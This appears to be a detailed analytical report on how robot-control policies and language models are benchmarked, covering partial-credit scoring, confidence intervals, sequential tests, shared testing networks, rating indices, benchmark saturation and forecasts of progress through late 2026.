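Another policy, G0.5, touched and moved the lid in every trial but got it halfway down only once, so it scored 26% for progress and 0% for success. If a new version nearly closed the lid in every trial, its progress score would rise to 75% but its success score would stay at 0%.

Progress scores and success rates can also rank policies differently. On a task of putting a cube in a drawer and closing it, π0.5 scored 64% for progress and G0.5 scored 63%, but their success rates were 48% and 60%. On placing a mug on a coaster, G0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both scored 35% for progress, but GR00T succeeded in 12% of trials and G0.5 in none.

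The value of a point depends on how the testers divide up the task. In the screwdriver task, a robot earns a quarter of the marks for approaching the screwdriver and another quarter for touching it. In the bowl-stacking task, it earns nothing until it has lifted a bowl. A robot that scores 50% may therefore never have picked anything up in the first task, but may have carried a bowl to the right place in the second.

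Partial credit is most useful when almost nothing succeeds. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, five policies each had 25 trials at each of five tasks, including putting a plate in a rack and loading a washing machine. None of the 625 trials succeeded, but average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Developers can use these scores to see which policy gets further, and the results for individual stages to see what to fix. For example, MolmoAct2 needs to push the laptop lid a little further at the end, while G0.5 has trouble soon after first contact. A buyer still needs the success rate, because partial scores don't show how often a robot finishes the task.

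### How many trials a claim needs

A success rate from a few trials is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The Wilson interval is a good way to calculate that range for small samples. With an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

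The table applies the formula to four results with the same observed rate of 90%.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88–92% |

After nine successes in ten trials, the robot's true failure rate could plausibly be from 2% to 40%. Halving the width of that range would take roughly four times as many trials.

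A perfect score is also uncertain. π0.5 placed the mug on the coaster in all 25 trials, and Nguyen and colleagues list its success rate as 100% with a standard error of zero. The usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives zero when every trial succeeds. The Wilson interval for this result is more realistic and runs from 87% to 100%.

Rare failures require far more testing. If a robot's failure rate is $q$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 0.1%, the tester needs enough trials that a robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would get through them only 5% of the time:

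$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995 .$$

Running 3,000 trials at two minutes each takes about 100 hours, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested. Three thousand successes with one mug on one bench would be strong evidence about that mug and bench, but not about wet glasses in a crowded sink.

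### Stopping a test early

Testers comparing two policies often want to stop once one is clearly better. But running an ordinary significance test repeatedly as the results come in raises the chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced checks, two equally good policies have about a 19% chance of showing a "significant" difference at least once, instead of the intended 5%.

Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. A simple version uses only the decisive pairs of trials, in which one policy succeeds and the other fails:

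1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 1.5 each time A wins a decisive pair, and by 0.5 each time B does.
3. Stop and declare A better if the score reaches 20.

If the policies are equally good, A and B are equally likely to win each decisive pair, so the score stays the same on average, because (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. To look for an advantage in either direction, the tester can keep a second score for B and raise both thresholds to 40.

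The test can stop after eight straight wins for A, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. If B wins once, A needs ten wins. If A's true win rate in decisive pairs is 95%, the test takes about nine such pairs on average, compared with about 25 if the rate is 75%.

The saving is much smaller for two good policies. Suppose A succeeds in 90% of trials and B in 80%, independently of each other. Only about a quarter of pairs are decisive, and the test takes roughly 180 pairs on average. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because the test is more likely to end during a lucky streak, so a team that needs to know the size of the lead should run more trials after choosing the winner.

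### Sharing the cost of real trials

Few laboratories can afford thousands of trials in many places, so several projects share robots or staff. They differ in how much they standardise.

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps its robots in one place and lets developers test their policies over the internet. Its first benchmark, Table30, provides a common set of tasks for comparing vision-language-action models. Sharing equipment removes differences between laboratories' robots, and developers don't need to buy the hardware. However, a policy that does well on these robots may have trouble with another camera or table. Developers who submit many versions can also tune them to the benchmark's tasks.

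*RoboDojo* (2026) also standardises the workspace and the resets. It gives each policy ten trials at each of 18 real tasks, on three types of robot. For a human reference, remote operators with more than 1,500 hours of practice control the same equipment under the same task rules. Their results help separate the policy's limits from the hardware's.

*RoboArena* (2025) standardises much less. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, but must compare two policies without knowing which is which. The project collected more than 600 comparisons of seven policies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, seven academic institutions ran the comparisons, all with one type of arm. The resulting ranking matched a much more exhaustive set of trials better than conventional single-site tests did.

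The freedom to choose tasks makes the RoboArena tests more varied, but the tests can't isolate the effect of a single factor such as lighting. Such a network is also difficult to keep running because volunteers have their own research to do.

### RoboColosseum

RoboColosseum uses both standard and freely chosen tasks, and employs up to 30 full-time operators. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, it collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks, food courts and factories. The robots were a low-cost SO-101 arm, a Franka research arm, a two-armed robot called YAM and the G1 humanoid. O'Shei says the planned network will have more than 100 robots and 140 environments. The organisers have promised academic laboratories and partners 10,000 free hours of testing.

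In the Open Track, which produced the 5,699 comparisons, evaluators chose tasks that the policies had not been specially trained for. No system succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any task category, such as stacking or opening and closing. The success rate was 30.7% for tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but 0.4% for those rated 9 or 10.

In 901 comparisons with vision-language-action models, general-purpose language models made more progress 394 times, less progress 265 times and the same progress 242 times. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points higher than the vision-language-action models, while Grok 4.7 scored 7.5 points lower. These are differences in partial credit, so the language models may not have finished more tasks.

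The Fine-tune Track uses the standard tasks. Each policy trains on the same 100 demonstrations of a task and is then tested in 25 trials. The table gives average success rates over five tasks for each robot.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Two-armed YAM | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
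| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

A developer who tested only on the SO-101 would choose GR00T, which came last on the two-armed robot. The difference in robots may not fully explain the change in ranking, because the tasks also differed. Even on the same robot, results varied widely between tasks, which averages don't show. On the Franka arm, LingBot opened the drawer in every trial but never put the marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 88% of trials.

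The Open Track was also a poor guide to performance after further training. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five vision-language-action models in the Open Track and first in the Fine-tune Track. The two tracks differ in their tasks and starting versions of the policies, and five policies are too few for a precise comparison. Still, someone who plans to train a policy further on their own demonstrations shouldn't rely on a ranking made before that training.

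To check whether the Open Track ranking depended on the choice of sites, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two groups and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order for both the Franka and the two-armed robot, but only 59% for the SO-101. Guessing would give 50%, so the SO-101 ranking is weak evidence even though it comes from many trials.

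Choosing pairs of systems carefully can reduce the number of comparisons needed. When the researchers concentrated on pairs whose order was most uncertain, they reached about 90% agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, versus roughly 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly. Random subsets took about 4,755 comparisons to reach 95% agreement, but this figure is hard to interpret because a subset that large contains 83% of the data behind the full ranking. A fresh set of comparisons would be a more independent check.

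### What makes a real place new

A policy can be tested on a real robot in the same place where its training data was collected. In the Fine-tune Track, operators collected the demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot and surroundings. All five Franka tasks took place in one office in Shenzhen, so the 84% for π0.5 measures how well it learned those tasks in that office.

A place is new to a policy only if its developers collected no training data there and didn't use results from there to choose between versions. Different kinds of new place also test different things:

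| Place | What is usually new | What may stay familiar |
|---|---|---|
| The bench where the policy trained | Positions of objects | Robot, cameras, lighting and furniture |
| Another laboratory | Lighting, table and individual robot | Tidy workspace, standard equipment and expert staff |
| An unseen home | Layout, furniture, belongings and residents | Types of object and task |
| A working factory | Production deadlines and the cost of mistakes | Parts, containers and layout, if engineers prepared for them |

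A factory isn't necessarily a harder test than a home, even though mistakes cost more there. The robot may see the same few parts all day, and engineers can fix the position of every container.

For claims about homes in general, the number of homes matters more than the number of trials in each. Let $\sigma_h$ be how much the true success rate varies between homes, $\sigma_t$ the random variation between trials in a home, $H$ the number of homes and $N$ the total number of trials. The standard error of the average is roughly

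$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_h^2}{H} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{N}} .$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 percentage points between homes ($\sigma_h$) and 45 between trials in the same home ($\sigma_t$). One hundred trials in a single home give a standard error of about 20 points, while ten trials in each of ten homes give about 8. Running 1,000 trials in the single home would barely reduce the error, because extra trials there don't measure how other homes differ.

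### Physical Intelligence in unseen homes

Physical Intelligence built π0.5 to work in homes where it had not trained. The training data for the 2025 version included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. The company then tested it in three other homes, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket, and scored the trials with partial credit.

The company also trained versions on data from fewer homes and compared them in mock-up rooms. Performance improved as the number of training homes grew. The version trained on about 100 homes did about as well as one that had also trained in the test rooms, so unfamiliar rooms were little disadvantage by then. This comparison is better evidence of transfer than a high score alone because it separates the difficulty of the tasks from the unfamiliarity of the rooms.

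Three real homes are too few to support a claim about homes in general. Even if the robot had passed a test in all three, it might pass in only 37% of homes, since a robot with that pass rate would pass in all three about 5% of the time ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). Short tests also can't show how often the robot would break something or need help over months in one household. Nor do they cover jobs such as cooking, or work around children who take an interest in the robot.

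### Gemini Robotics 2.5 on Mercedes-Benz production lines

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model. One test took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from a bulk bin in the order the line needed them and put each in the matching container. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

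This setting is more demanding than a laboratory bench, and it comes close to a pilot on Epoch AI's scale of deployment stages. But Google didn't publish the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The Wilson interval for the 96% success rate would be 80% to 99% if it came from 24 successes in 25 trials, or 94% to 97% if it came from 480 in 500.

It is also unclear what counts as one success. Suppose a container set needs ten brackets. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes only about 66% of sets without a mistake. If the 96% refers to complete sets, the robot places about 99.6% of brackets correctly. At one bracket a minute, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift in the first case and about two in the second.

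Google also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with the earlier model, success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The dustpan result suggests that a model can handle factory brackets well and still fail at an ordinary household job about half the time.

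The factory result doesn't show whether the robot could handle different parts, or move to another plant without new training. A more informative follow-up would report every intervention over several full shifts, the time per bracket and the results from each plant separately. It would also include a plant where Google had collected no data, to test transfer.

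## Combining scores into a measure of progress

Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96% of the time with metal brackets, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% on the 16 tasks of Ember-0. These figures can't show which model controls robots better, because the tasks, robots and scoring rules differ. Averaging each model's scores wouldn't help, since a model's average could be higher just because it wasn't tested on the hard benchmarks. Researchers have to put results from different tests on a common scale to follow progress over several years.

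### From benchmark scores to ratings

One approach relies on comparisons within a benchmark, where policies face the same tasks under the same rules. As in chess, each policy gets a rating $R$, and the difference between two ratings gives the odds that one policy will outscore the other. In the Robot Intelligence Index from Playground, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds:

$$\text{odds that A outscores B} = 10^{(R_A-R_B)/400} .$$

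Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of about 120 points means odds of 2 to 1. π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051. The difference of 801 points gives

$$10^{801/400} \approx 100 ,$$

so GPT-6.2 Astra should outscore π0 about 99% of the time when both attempt the same benchmark.

Ratings also make it possible to compare policies that nobody has run on the same test. Suppose policy A outscores B on three benchmarks out of four, and B outscores C on three out of four. Each lead corresponds to 191 points, so A leads C by 382 points, which implies odds of 9 to 1 that A outscores C on a given benchmark. This estimate is reasonable if one underlying skill decides most results, but it can be badly wrong if A is good at precise work, C is good at finding objects, and the next benchmark is mostly about finding objects.

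Very high odds are also hard to confirm from direct comparisons. If one policy outscored another in all of 50 independent comparisons, the true odds could plausibly be as low as 16 to 1. An estimate of 100 to 1 therefore usually depends on the rating model as well as on direct results.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different approach, which the group uses for its index of general AI capability. It draws on item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. The expected score is

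$$S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}} .$$

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Raising its capability by 2, 4 or 6 raises the score to 88%, 98% or 99.8%, so each equal gain in capability adds less to the score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks so that its index still works after scores on individual ones level off near 100%. It also converts index values back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The odds that one model outscores another are harder to interpret, because a win by 51% to 50% counts the same as a win by 90% to 10%.

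### Doubling every five months, then every five weeks

Playground's main finding, published in November 2026, is that the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. The company sells evaluations to developers of robot models, so dramatic findings also help it attract customers. The table divides the two years into three periods. Some of its growth figures are the company's own, and the rest are calculated from those.

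| Period | Growth in the leader's odds against π0 | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to August 2025 | About 5 times | 4 to 5 months |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4 times | 9 to 10 months |
| August to November 2026 | More than 9 times | 4 weeks |

The last row compares only the start and end of the period, while the company's figure of five weeks comes from a curve fitted to the successive leaders since 1 September. The table also shows that the five-month figure averages a fast start, a slow year and a jump at the end.

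The jump itself was also uneven. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and two other systems held the lead in turn at odds near 20 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the odds to 50 to 1, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, raised them to 104 to 1. These two models added 281 points in eight days, almost three-quarters of the three-month gain. A curve fitted just before they came out would have shown little growth since GPT-6 Astra's release in early September.

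Two other measurements support the view that robot control improved sharply. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. Over the same three months, the share of their tasks on which the leading policy succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. The previous rise, from 17% to 25%, took a year. This measure doesn't depend on π0 or the rating formula. The Ember-0 score also doubled in two months.

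The improvement came mainly from language models. Dedicated robot models also improved, but only at about the two-year pace. Precision tasks changed most abruptly. They showed no measurable progress in the year to August, and then the leader's odds rose 21-fold.

### Coding ability and the newest leaders

Many language models control robots by writing code, so models that program better should also be better at controlling robots. Playground compared the ratings of 21 language models with their average percentile on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81. It then fitted a trend line to the 13 models released before October and used that line to predict the ratings of newer models.

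GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which corresponds to about nine times the predicted odds. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the line. GPT-6.2 Sol is 237 points above it, but its rating comes from a single robot benchmark. Comparing successive models shows the same break with the trend:

| Change of model | Average coding percentile | Gain in robot rating |
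|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | 317 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | 70 points |

Percentiles could exaggerate the break, because they leave little room for the best models to rise. A large improvement in coding might move a model only from the 79th percentile to the 86th. But percentiles can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 4 Carbon is almost as high on the coding scale and is close to the line. Adding a measure of general intelligence to the prediction barely changes the result, and GPT-6.2 Astra is still 362 points above the predicted score.

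The company believes that AI laboratories are now training their models specifically for robot use, though it acknowledges that public results can't establish whether this caused the gain. Better spatial vision could also explain it. The cause matters for forecasting, because the first round of robot training may bring a large gain that later rounds can't repeat, whereas gains from broader improvements in how models perceive space might continue with each new generation.

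### What odds against π0 leave out

A policy can have excellent odds against π0 and still fail most of the time, because π0 itself performs poorly on hard tasks. An NVIDIA leaderboard for the simulated RoboLab benchmark lists π0's results in three sets of trials: 27 successes in 420, 16 in 840 and 1 in 220. In the last set, a policy that fails nine times in ten would average 22 successes, so it would outscore π0 almost every time.

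The index also mixes simulated and real tests. Suppose policy A outscores policy B on eight simulated benchmarks, and B outscores A on both benchmarks that use a physical robot. If all ten count equally, A gets odds of 4 to 1 and a lead of about 240 points. Separate ratings for simulated and real tests would show that B did better on physical robots.

Some evidence suggests that the mixture does less harm than it could. NVIDIA reports that the order of policies in RoboLab's simulations agrees closely with their ratings in *RoboArena*, the network of real-robot comparisons. This supports using simulation to rank the kinds of policy that both projects tested. It is weaker support for using simulation to rank language models that write their own control code, since they may exploit a simulator in different ways.

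Gaps in the data are hard to fix. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that keep adding new systems. Some research teams choose which policies to test when they write a paper and never update the list. A new model may then share few tests with older ones, so its rating depends on a long chain of comparisons.

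### Saturation in RoboDojo and other benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, though important differences can remain. A policy with a 99% success rate fails a third as often as one with 97%. But a tester would need about 760 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and real-robot benchmarks rarely include that many.

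RoboDojo looked far from saturation at its release in July 2026. 网易's *RoboTwin原班团队再下场，构建具身评测珠峰* (2026) reports that the best of 30 policies succeeded in 8.80% of simulated trials, and that the leading policy on real robots succeeded in 12.8%. Human experts reached 76.03% in simulation and 100% on real robots. The simulated and real tests use different tasks, so the higher real score doesn't mean policies did better outside the simulator.

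By October, a system called WorldScape R²SI had reached 39.35% on the benchmark's agent track, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*. Its headline score of 46.58 was higher because it includes partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 on the same track and never completed 16 of the tasks.

The rise from 8.80% to 39.35% isn't a clean measure of three months' progress. The July figure describes single policies, while the agent track tests whole systems that can make plans and use other software. WorldScape R²SI also reviews its failures and rewrites its own instructions. One task allowed 200 control steps to line up three blocks with a ruler, and the system at first needed about 215. After revising its method, it averaged 140 on the same eight layouts. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped object, the revised method also worked on three new layouts, so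 the system had learned more than a fixed sequence of movements. But some of its improvement came from practice on the benchmark's own tasks.

RoboDojo's organisers have tried to limit tuning to the test. According to *RoboDojo*, the main scores come from public layouts, and the organisers use hidden layouts to check for overfitting. A much higher score on the public layouts than on the hidden ones would suggest that a system had overfitted. Developers who want a verified result must also release the trained model and code.

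The overall figure also depends on how the organisers weight the tasks. In simulation, they give five groups equal weight, although one contains 12 generalisation tasks and another only six memory tasks, so each memory task counts twice as much as each generalisation task. An overall figure can also hide large differences in progress between groups. WorldScape R²SI succeeded in 15.5% of precision trials, 34.25% of long-task trials and 35.83% of generalisation trials. If the agent track uses the same averaging, WorldScape R²SI must have averaged about 56% across the other two groups, memory and unfamiliar instructions.

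Tests by Robocurve also show this. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes the company as building independent benchmarks for real-world robot work. Robocurve reported a score of 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra on its easiest tier of tasks and dropped the benchmark. But on the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, the top language model fully finished only about one in ten.

The 97% can't be an ordinary average success rate, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only 60% of trials on one of the tier's six tasks. Even if it never failed at the other five, equal weighting would give

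$$\frac{5 \times 100\% + 60\%}{6} \approx 93\% .$$

The 97% must therefore come from another scoring rule. Partial credit could explain it if the sixth task averaged 82%, which would require the failed trials to earn a little over half the available points. Whatever the rule, a task that the model fails four times in ten isn't saturated, and developers could still learn from repeating it.

A benchmark may saturate soon even when current scores are modest. 量子位 reports that XDOF, the company behind Ember-0, expects models to saturate Ember-0 before long, although the best result is only 41.2%. Saturation also affects combined ratings. When two policies score close to 100%, chance largely decides which one scores higher, so their ratings move closer together. Adding a harder benchmark could widen the gap again without any change in either policy.

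### Robots' Last Exam and the meaning of a zero

The opposite problem arises when a test is so hard that every system scores zero. In Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November 2026, models must complete whole jobs such as making milk tea, preparing coffee and scanning goods at a till. According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), the test's developers started from a database of occupations and selected 5,070 candidate tasks. They used manuals, recipes and videos of workers to define the jobs, then rebuilt real workplaces in a simulator. The model receives an order but no step-by-step instructions.

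The simulated equipment has to work as well as look right. A scanner adds an item to the till only if the barcode is in view, and coffee grounds become firmer when the robot presses them. The simulation also includes liquids, grains and cloth, which many earlier benchmarks left out.

In the first round, nine models attempted 16 workflows in two versions. In one, they controlled a pair of free-floating grippers and a movable camera. In the other, they controlled a simulated two-armed mobile robot with the usual limits on its joints and reach.

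| Model | Free-floating grippers | Robot body |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The other six models also scored zero with the robot body. On AA-Robotics-Sim, by contrast, Artificial Analysis recorded 61 successes in 100 trials for GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that success at short tasks is a poor predictor of completing a whole job.

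Each model ran each workflow only once. A model with no successes in 16 runs could still plausibly have a true average success rate as high as 17%. The zeros also give no way to rank the nine models, since one might fail at the last step of every job and another might never pick anything up. Partial scores would help here for the same reason as in the humanoid trials where nothing succeeded.

The difference between the two columns is more informative for Fable 5.2 than for the others. It completed five workflows with the floating grippers and none of those five with the robot body. If the body made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that all five differences favored the same setup. This is fairly good evidence that joint limits and reach were an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's single success is too little to support the same conclusion.

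A zero can also mean that a task is impossible under the test's rules. To rule this out, the developers included a workflow only after a reference agent with access to the simulator's internal data had completed it. This check works only if the agent had the same physical limits as the models. A workflow that floating grippers can finish might require the robot to reach somewhere its arms can't go.

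Subtask scores help explain why whole workflows are so hard. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of 80 individual subtasks, each starting from a correctly prepared scene. 新浪科技 attributes the lower workflow scores to small errors, such as loosely packed coffee, that carry over into later steps. But workflow scores would be low even if subtasks failed independently. If an average workflow has five subtasks, the chance of completing them all is about $0.4875^5 \approx 2.8\%$, or roughly half a success in 16 attempts. Opus 5.5 completed two workflows with the floating grippers, so carried-over errors aren't needed to explain its low score, though they may well contribute.

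The successes took a lot of time and computation. Fable 5.2 averaged about five hours and 54 million input tokens (the units of text and image data that a model reads) per workflow. About 38% of its tool requests involved programming or files, while GPT-6.2 Astra, Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro only moved the grippers and checked the sensors during the long tasks. Five hours per order is too slow for a café, but developers now have a specific difference in method to try.

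The developers also checked the simulator against a real two-armed robot on pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. A program written by GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 85.6% of real trials overall, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is encouraging for short tasks involving liquids and soft objects, but it doesn't validate the scores for whole workflows, where small physical errors have many more chances to accumulate. The real robot was also a different model from the simulated one.

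### Forecasting a year from three months of data

Playground uses its trends to forecast results on the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. If the pace since September continues for a year, the top system would finish about nine in ten of these tasks, up from one in ten now. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. In the faster case, the company also expects each completed task to cost about $12 instead of $115 and take about three minutes instead of 30, only because the system would fail less often.

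The lower cost follows from the success rate. At about $11.50 per attempt, each success would cost about $12.80 if nine in ten attempts succeeded. The forecast is cautious in one respect, because it assumes no savings from cheaper or faster models. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra stops for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and a higher success rate alone wouldn't shorten these long pauses.

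The success rates are much less certain. If the odds of beating π0 double every five weeks, they grow about 1,350-fold in a year, compared with about 5-fold if they double every five months. These odds don't directly give the chance of finishing a task, so the forecast also needs an assumption about how ratings translate into completed tasks. In the faster case, the success rate rises from 10% to 90%, an 81-fold increase in the odds of completion.

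The result depends heavily on the assumed pace. If the ratings doubled every ten weeks instead of every five, and the same relationship held, the odds of completion would rise ninefold over the year, and the top system would finish about half the hardest tasks. Three months of data, with most of the gain coming from two releases, are not enough to rule out either outcome.

A system can also average one success in ten in very different ways. It might finish every hard task occasionally, in which case greater reliability could raise all the scores together. Or it might finish a few tasks regularly and never finish the rest, as GPT-6 Astra did with 16 RoboDojo tasks. Reaching nine in ten would then require new abilities, and past gains on the easier tasks would be a weaker guide to how soon systems might develop them.

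Robotics also has a long record of overly optimistic forecasts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. These forecasts concerned household products, not benchmark scores, so their failure is weak evidence about whether RoboDojo-RC scores will rise. It is a better reason to doubt that a high score would quickly lead to useful household robots.

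The two rates of improvement should be easy to tell apart before the year is over. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's rating of 2,051 in late November 2026, doubling every five weeks would put the leader near 2,360 by late February 2027, while doubling every five months would put it near 2,120. The comparison would only be useful if Playground kept the same mix of benchmarks or recalculated the old ratings with any new benchmarks included.
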